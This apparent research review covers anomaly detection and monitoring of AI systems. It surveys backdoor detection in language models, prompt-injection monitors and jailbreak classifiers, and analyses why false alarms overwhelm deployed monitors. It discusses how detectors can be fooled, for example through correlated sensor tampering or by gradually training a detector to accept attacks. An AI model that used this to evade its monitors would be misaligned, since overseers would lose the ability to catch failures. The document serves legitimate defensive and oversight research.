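EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that methods using attribution or probe shift did not consistently beat baselines that use only activations, even though they are more closely tied to why a model gave its answer and so might be expected to be more selective. They did help on one task, in which Mistral judged whether one sentence follows from another. Attribution with the local outlier factor scored 0.93 there, compared with 0.57 for activations with Mahalanobis distance. But combining the two kinds of features did not improve the average over all tasks.

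The detectors based on activations were nearly interchangeable. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with that of the count of new sparse features. A simple geometric quantity accounted for most of their success:

S = (distance between the average Alice and Bob activations)² / (total variance of the activations).

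If the averages are 2 units apart and the total variance is 400, S is 0.01. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when S was below about 0.01 and that few did badly when it was above 0.1. The detectors worked when Bob's cases happened to lie far from Alice's, and S does not distinguish a flawed rule from a harmless change of the same size.

EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls the Llama results discouraging. Llama followed Bob's rule less strongly than Mistral did, but it clearly followed the rule on some tasks and was more accurate than Mistral on most. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behavior that these methods don't reliably detect. Sparse autoencoders had seemed promising because they might separate concepts that are mixed together in raw activations, but they did no better than plain Mahalanobis distance. Normalizing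 flows, which learn to transform activations into a simpler distribution, did no better either. EleutherAI then gave the work a lower priority. Two models are too few to show whether detection generally gets harder as models improve.

### Nudging the model's weights

A newer method leaves activations aside. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, start from the idea that if a model handles two inputs by the same mechanism, a small change to its weights should affect both in similar ways. Their test has four steps:

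1. Make many small random changes to the weights, keeping them close to the trained values.
2. After each change, record the model's loss on every trusted input and on the new one. For the new input, the loss measures how far the model has moved from its own original answer, so nobody needs to know the right answer.
3. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted input.
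4. Average the correlations, and flag the input if the result is low.

Suppose a trusted input has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 under four changes. A new input with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 passes because its losses have a correlation of 1 with those of the trusted input. Another, with losses of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, has a correlation of 0 and looks suspicious.

The main tests use *backdoors*, hidden behaviors that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a trigger. On image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues rate each defense by the fall in successful attacks minus any fall in accuracy, rescaled so that 1 is perfect. Their method averaged 0.93 and the best rival 0.83. If every attack succeeded without the defense, a rating of 0.93 means that the remaining attacks and the lost accuracy add up to 14 percentage points. For example, the defense could stop every attack but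 reject 14% of the images that the model gets right. Keenan and colleagues also picked the threshold that gave each detector its best rating, which requires knowing which images carry the trigger.

On language models, the new method's AUROC was between 0.98 and 1. In one test, the model became hostile if a short biography showed that the user was a software engineer. The new method's AUROC on this test was 0.98, compared with 0.55 for Mahalanobis distance. The method also worked on a model whose trainers had deliberately disguised the backdoor.

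The harmless cases in all these backdoor tests came from the same source as the trusted ones, so the results are weak evidence of how detectors handle harmless novelty. A perfect score on quirky addition is weak evidence too, because that test left out the step from easy to hard questions.

Two side experiments come closer. When Keenan and colleagues gave photographs of house numbers to a classifier of animals and vehicles, the photographs formed their own groups, far from everything else. On a standard benchmark for CIFAR-10, a modified version of the method detected new classes with an AUROC of 0.87 when they resembled the known ones and 0.90 when they did not. A nearest-neighbor detector scored 0.91 and 0.93. An alarm is correct in these cases, because none of the classifier's possible answers is. But the method evidently responds to unfamiliar objects about as strongly as an ordinary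 novelty detector.

In the other experiment, the researchers added noise to the trusted images and left the test images clean, so the harmless test images differed from the trusted ones in a way that shouldn't matter. With the strongest noise, plain averaging still scored 0.985, but a variant that averages within each class and takes the highest result fell from 0.997 to 0.717. So whether a detector tolerates a harmless difference may depend on a detail of its scoring rule that has little effect in the usual tests.

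The theory behind the method also doesn't settle whether it would flag harmless novelty. A hidden backdoor must not disturb ordinary behavior, so it should depend on changes to the weights that barely affect the trusted losses. Keenan and colleagues confirmed this in a network with about 12,500 weights. The same reasoning applies to an honest skill that no trusted case requires. If a model predicts the outcome of a new drill with the same machinery it uses on ordinary nights, its loss on the drill should move with the trusted losses and the case should pass. If it needs machinery it never used on the trusted nights, the method will probably flag an honest defense as readily as a backdoor.

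### Wrong readings and changed mechanisms

*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) presents CALI, a method that tries to tell whether something unusual really happened or an instrument recorded it wrongly. CALI works on tables of measurements, not neural networks, but an overseer at the vault needs to make a similar distinction.

Suppose the temperature in a sealed tank determines the pressure, and the temperature reading jumps. If the pressure rises too, the tank is really hotter, but if it doesn't, the thermometer is probably broken. In CALI's model, each quantity has a true value X\* and a reading X, which are normally equal. A *measurement anomaly* replaces only X, so nothing else changes. A *mechanistic anomaly* replaces X\*, and the effects spread to everything that depends on it. CALI searches for the combination of anomalies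 that best explains a row of data, and adds another anomaly only if it improves the explanation enough to outweigh a penalty for assuming another rare event.

In the vault, a new defense would be a changed mechanism whose effects all agree, while a covered lens would be a wrong reading. CALI's assumptions make this comparison less encouraging. It needs a graph of what causes what, either supplied by the user or learned from the data, and it assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that faults are rare and independent. A thief who fakes the camera and pressure plate readings together violates the independence assumption and leaves a row of data that looks like any ordinary night. The readings also must not influence the system they measure, which rules out an AI that acts on the camera footage. If a quantity has no measured effects, no amount of data can distinguish a changed mechanism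 from a wrong reading.

Suhr and colleagues tested CALI on simulated data with 15 variables, on cell-signalling measurements and on a physical test rig. Given the correct graph and the number of faults, CALI located 90% of the causes of medium-strength anomalies in the rig. Every method located few causes in the cell data, where the anomalies were weaker. CALI also distinguished the two kinds of anomaly better than a simpler rule did, but Suhr and colleagues scored this only on causes CALI had already located correctly.

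In a set of 5,000 New York taxi trips, CALI correctly flagged a measurement error in a trip recorded as covering 9.4 miles in 12 seconds. Its most confident mechanistic anomalies included a $220 fare for a trip of no distance, which may have been fraud, and two trips at $52, the legitimate flat fare for Kennedy Airport. The airport trips did follow a different pricing rule, which is all CALI is designed to detect. But for an auditor looking for fraud, they are harmless novelty, and CALI put them in the same category as the suspicious trip.

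### A test with matched cases

The missing experiment needs trusted cases, honest novel cases and real breakdowns, with the last two groups matched for how unusual they look. CALD's benign and harmful shifts come closest, but they are whole batches of data and nobody matched them. Erik Jenner lists the difference between trusted and normal untrusted data as one of the things that might make these tasks hard, and suggests studying it directly. The vault programs would be a good place to start, since the code settles whether the diamond is there. The test could run as follows:

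1. Write honest cases of several kinds: new surroundings, new defenses and harmless interference with the sensors, including the cases that Roger and colleagues left out. Write breakdowns that involve equally varied tampering. Report cases like the atomic copy separately, because people may disagree about the right answer.
2. Use a separate model to measure how far each program lies from the nearest trusted one. Pair every honest case with a breakdown at about the same distance and drop those without a partner.
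3. Run ordinary novelty detectors on the pairs. Their AUROC should be close to 0.5. If it is clearly higher, the breakdowns still look stranger and the matching needs more work.
4. Set each detector's threshold on trusted cases alone, for example where it flags 1% of them. Then report the share it flags in each group.

Some invented results show why step 4 matters:

| Detector | Trusted cases flagged | Honest novel cases flagged | Breakdowns flagged |
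|---|---|---|---|
| Responds only to novelty | 1% | 80% | 80% |
| Ranks cases well, but its threshold doesn't carry over | 1% | 90% | 100% |
| Selective | 1% | 5% | 80% |

The second detector could still have a higher AUROC than the third.

A model can process ordinary-looking inputs in unusual ways, so a second version of the test should also match the pairs on how far the model's activations are from the trusted ones. That distance then can't separate the groups, so a detector that still succeeds must be using something else, such as attribution or changes in loss. This would show whether looking at mechanisms adds anything to looking at activations, which EleutherAI's experiments left open.

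The kinds of novelty in the test should also be new to whoever tunes the detector. Otherwise the detector may learn to recognize particular tricks, much as Lee and Kang's detectors learned to recognize particular image collections. Jenner warns that any benchmark with known answers may poorly represent real cases, and a set of Python vaults certainly could. But the test would take little work, since about 300 honest novel cases with no alarms would be enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the false-positive rate for that mix of cases is below 1%.

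## Whether false alarms can be kept rare enough at scale

If breakdowns are rare, a detector can be useless even with a false-positive rate below 1%. An AI with millions of users handles so many harmless cases that wrongly flagging even a small share of them would produce more alarms than reviewers could check.

### How many alarms are real

Let b be the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are breakdowns, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. A share b·t of all cases are breakdowns that the detector catches, and a share (1 − b)·f are harmless cases that it flags. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are real is

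b·t / (b·t + (1 − b)·f).

Suppose an AI handles 10 million cases a day and a human concept breaks down in one of every million. A detector that catches 90% of breakdowns and flags 1% of harmless cases raises 9 real alarms and about 100,000 false ones a day, so only about one alarm in 11,000 is real. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing a day's alarms would take more than 8,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 1,000 people.

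Catching every breakdown would hardly help, since it would only raise the number of real alarms from 9 to 10 a day. For half the alarms to be real, the detector can raise no more than 9 false ones a day, a false-positive rate of about 9 in 10 million. Showing that a detector is this good would take about 3.3 million harmless cases without an alarm, compared with 300 for a rate of 1%. The mix of cases would have to match what the AI handles in use.

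Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each affecting ten records. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every affected record could flag no more than about one in 100,000 harmless records. At one in 1,000, about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson wrote that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people lose faith in a device when half its alarms are false, though nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security. Old advice to burglars was to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the staff were used to false alarms.

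In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson wrote that machine learning is better at recognizing things similar to its training examples than at finding new kinds of attack. They added that an unusual event is often not an attack, so an operator has to work out what each alarm means.

### Why novelty causes most false alarms

A single false-positive rate hides the difference between familiar and novel cases. If n is the share of harmless cases that are novel, the overall rate is

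f = n · f_novel + (1 − n) · f_familiar.

Suppose the detector flags 60% of harmless novel cases and 0.1% of familiar ones. The table shows the results for 10 million cases a day as the share of novel cases grows.

| Share of cases that are novel | False alarms from novel cases | False alarms from familiar cases | Novel cases' share of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 120,000 | 9,800 | 92% |
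| 10% | 600,000 | 9,000 | 99% |
| 30% | 1,800,000 | 7,000 | 99.6% |

The detector is the same in every row, but its overall false-positive rate rises from 1.3% to 18%. Improving the detector on familiar cases would barely lower that rate. The 60% figure is invented, and researchers disagree about how often a mechanism-based detector would flag harmless novelty, but CALD flagged roughly half the batches from benign shifts.

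An alarm about a novel case may also carry very little information. Suppose 2% of cases are novel and all ten of the day's breakdowns are among them. A novel case picked at random then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being a breakdown. For a flagged novel case, the chance is still only about 1 in 13,000, because the detector also flags 60% of the harmless ones. If it flagged 1% of them, the chance would be about 1 in 220.

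*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case at Google DeepMind in which harmless novelty caused false alarms. The team trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks, and chose the thresholds using short prompts. One design flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts but 82% of ordinary prompts with a very large amount of code attached. For the design they selected for further tests, the rate rose only from 0.7% to 1.2%. So designers can make a detector tolerate a particular kind of novelty, at least when they know which kind to expect.

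### One task can set off many alarms

An AI agent that works through a task in many steps gives a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. If the monitor flags a share p of harmless steps and its errors are independent, the share of harmless tasks with at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

where k is the number of steps. With p = 5%, this is 40% for ten steps and 64% for twenty. It is lower if the false alarms tend to fall in the same few tasks.

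Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested whether monitors that rank cases well also work as alarms. In one test, an agent read data containing hidden instructions, and the monitors used the agent's internal activity to predict whether it would obey them. Gao ran each task ten times and counted a false alarm for the task if a monitor flagged any harmless run. One monitor ranked cases well (AUROC 0.92), but with a threshold meant to allow false alarms on 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed at least once. Two others, with thresholds meant to allow 10%, raised false alarms on 18.7% and 20.0% of tasks. An operator who runs each task once would see fewer false alarms, but couldn't tell from the AUROC how many to expect.

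### When false alarms are affordable

More than half the alarms can be false if each false alarm costs little. If a review costs $5, the 100,000 alarms in the first example cost about $500,000 a day, or $56,000 for each breakdown caught. That is worth paying if a breakdown means losing a million-dollar diamond, but not if it means a wrong shopping list. The $56,000 figure also depends on a reviewer recognizing the real alarm after dismissing 11,000 false ones.

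An alarm also doesn't have to stop anything. People can review the flagged cases, and ARC suggests retraining the AI on the ones that turn out to be bad. The overseer can also reject any flagged plan and ask for another. If the detector flags 60% of honest new plans and its errors are independent, at least one of five such plans passes 92% of the time. But asking for more plans also gives tampering plans more chances to pass. If the detector misses 10% of tampering plans, at least one of five passes 41% of the time.

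Xu's idea of adding cleared cases to the trusted set could also save work. If the 120,000 novel cases flagged in a day belong to 600 recurring kinds, 600 reviews could in principle clear them all. But wrongly clearing one case would also clear every later case of the same kind. Axelsson had already warned that an attacker might gradually teach an anomaly detector to treat an attack as ordinary.

### Checking in two stages

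The most promising way to reduce the burden of false alarms is to screen everything with a detector that uses little compute and pass only the flagged cases to one that uses more. False alarms in the first stage then use some extra compute but don't take up anyone's time.

Suppose the first stage catches 95% of breakdowns and flags 1% of harmless cases, and the second catches 95% and flags 0.1%. If their errors are independent, the rates multiply:

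| | Breakdowns | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| All cases in a day | 10 | about 10,000,000 |
| Flagged by the first stage | 9.5 | 100,000 |
| Flagged by both stages | 9.0 | 100 |

About one alarm in twelve is now real, and one person could review the day's alarms in about nine hours. If the second stage costs 50 times as much per case as the first, the two together cost 3% as much as running the second on every case.

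But if both detectors respond to novelty, their errors aren't independent. Suppose again that 2% of cases are novel, and that each detector flags 60% of harmless novel cases and 0.1% of familiar ones. Each has an overall false-positive rate of 1.3%, so multiplying the rates gives an estimate of about 1,700 false alarms a day. But even if their errors are independent among novel cases and among familiar ones, both flag the same 36% of the 200,000 novel cases, which produces about 72,000 false alarms a day.

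The second stage therefore needs different evidence. For example, opening the vault is better than analyzing the same footage again. The second stage also can't catch anything the first stage fails to flag. If a picture placed in front of the lens fools the first detector, the case never reaches the second.

Some evidence suggests that different types of detector make different mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's filters for *jailbreaks*, prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety rules. It compared a probe that reads Claude's internal activity with separate classifiers that read the text. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a text classifier caught more attacks than either did alone.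 *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a similar benefit from combining probes with language-model monitors. These results are good evidence that the two kinds of detector miss different attacks, but weaker evidence about false alarms, because detectors that miss different attacks can still flag the same unusual but harmless inputs.

### The cost of stopping or waiting

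Suppose every alarm stops the AI. Let p be the share of alarms that are real, B the harm that stopping prevents in a real breakdown, and S the harm it causes in a harmless case. Stopping is worthwhile only if

p · B > (1 − p) · S.

When one alarm in 11,000 is real, B has to be about 11,000 times as large as S, but after the two-stage check it only has to be 11 times as large.

In the vault example, B and S may be equal. If an alarm shuts down the AI while it is fighting off a robber with a new drill, the owner loses the diamond, just as if the AI had let a thief take it and faked the picture. Stopping then makes sense only if more than half the alarms are real, which in the first example requires a false-positive rate below 9 in 10 million. False alarms are also likely to come when a shutdown would do the most harm, because an AI does unusual things in emergencies.

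Handing flagged cases to people is safer than stopping, but it loses the AI's help on the cases where that help may be most valuable. Suppose 2% of an AI's solutions are novel and each is worth 100 times as much as a routine one. The novel solutions then account for about two-thirds of the total value. A detector that blocks 60% of them and 0.1% of the routine ones blocks only 1.3% of all solutions but loses 40% of the value.

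Delays can also do harm. According to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, acting on every signal is expensive when hackers are rare, but a detection system is useless if people ignore its signals. The paper studies rules about how long to wait before responding as a possible compromise. Such a wait is feasible for a suspicious login, but not for a robbery in progress.

The reviewers may also be unable to judge the cases they receive, as ARC cautions. People can do badly even with cases they can understand. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports a study in which Anthropic planted dangerous commands among the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. The 1,053 participants caught 13.6% of them, while an automatic classifier caught 89%. At the human rate, reviewers would recognize about one of the nine real alarms a day. They might do better with a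 short list of flagged cases than with a stream of routine approvals, but a plan too complicated for anyone to follow is harder to judge than a dangerous command.

### What monitoring teams report

For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people who build or run machine-learning systems in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Teams found it easy to detect that data had changed, but in five of the seven groups they struggled to tell whether the cause was a fault or just a trend, holiday or sales campaign. One participant said of the dashboard numbers, "Tricky thing is, they naturally go up or down."

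Two teams said that extensive monitoring produced many false positives. One of them had started to act only when several signals changed together, such as a rise in missing values along with a shift in the model's predictions, and found the results much cleaner. This is a version of the two-stage check and has the same weakness, since it misses faults that affect only one signal. Most teams still investigated alarms by hand, asking analysts and other departments what had happened. One team took about two weeks to trace a fault, and another took a few months to notice that a filter was removing a quarter of its data.

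One team had also retrained its model on data from a temporary event, and the model's performance fell once the event was over, which shows the risk of adding new data to the trusted set too quickly. Leest and colleagues relied on what people told them and did not measure false-positive rates. Still, these teams found it hard to separate harmless changes from harmful ones, even though they were monitoring for ordinary faults, usually with no adversary and with colleagues they could ask.

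### False-alarm rates in deployed systems

AI companies have published more precise figures for their filters against misuse. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers read users' prompts and Claude's answers separately. In the second version, a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a text classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this change made the system cheaper to run and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

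Claude Code also has a two-stage check, which Anthropic described in March 2026. A fast filter looks at each action the agent is about to take, and a slower check reasons about the actions the filter flags. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* gives Anthropic's error rates, and BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test by researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich on tasks they made deliberately ambiguous.

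| Detector | Harmless cases | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, first version | Real traffic | 0.38% |
| Constitutional Classifiers, second version | Real traffic | 0.05% |
| Google DeepMind's selected probe | Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% |
| Google DeepMind's selected probe | Single questions that resemble requests for attacks | 6.7% |
| Google DeepMind's selected probe | Conversations that resemble attacks | 11.5% |
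| Claude Code's action check | Real requests inside Anthropic | 0.4% |
| Claude Code's action check | Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 19.8% |

The Google DeepMind figures come from tests that guided the design of Gemini's deployed probes, not from the deployed system itself.

A detector's false-positive rate can be ten or even fifty times as high when the harmless cases resemble what it is meant to detect. Rates on real traffic are therefore low partly because much of that traffic is routine. Users who work in computer security get far more false alarms than average.

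The lowest false-alarm rate in the table, 0.05%, is still about 550 times the 9 in 10 million from the first example. At that rate, a system with 10 million cases a day flags 5,000 harmless ones. This may be tolerable when a false alarm means one refused answer, but it is worse for an agent, which can take many actions in a session. If the 0.4% rate applied independently to each of 100 actions in a session, about a third of harmless sessions would contain a false alarm.

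The figures for computing costs are more encouraging. Anthropic's first version added 23.7%, and the second adds about 1%. In a month-long trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage and the complete system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. In Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, the refusal rate was already 0.073%, so the second version improves mainly on cost. Kramár and colleagues passed about 8% of cases from their probe to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the difference in errors was within the margin of uncertainty.

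Monitoring agents seems to be more expensive. *Exstill* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors all tool use by its GPT-6 Astra model outside the company for signs of misalignment and describes the computing cost as significant. According to AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents*, an earlier monitor for coding agents inside the company reviewed tens of millions of task records in about five months and sent only about 1,000 conversations to people, or roughly seven a day. Many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system, and none reached the highest level of severity. A company can clearly review seven alarms a day, but the figure doesn't show how much the monitor missed.

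### Why a failed concept is harder to detect

These systems look for things their designers can describe in advance. Anthropic generated training examples from written rules about what Claude may and may not help with, and Google DeepMind had cybersecurity experts label prompts. A detector of failed concepts has no such examples, because nobody knows beforehand how the cameras might show the diamond in the vault when it isn't there.

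A filter for dangerous requests can also ignore most novelty. A question about an obscure poet may be unlike its training data but still obviously unrelated to chemical weapons. A detector for concept failures can't dismiss a case because of its topic, since a concept can fail in any subject. Its harmless cases are more like the security questions that gave Google DeepMind's probe its highest false-positive rates, because an honest new defense and a new way to fool the sensors may involve the same equipment and kind of plan.

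People can also check a filter's mistakes by reading the exchange. This is how a company knows that the alarms behind the 0.05% rate are mostly false, and how it can lower the rate further. At the vault, reviewing the footage again doesn't help, so the overseer can count the alarms but can't tell which are false unless someone can open the door.
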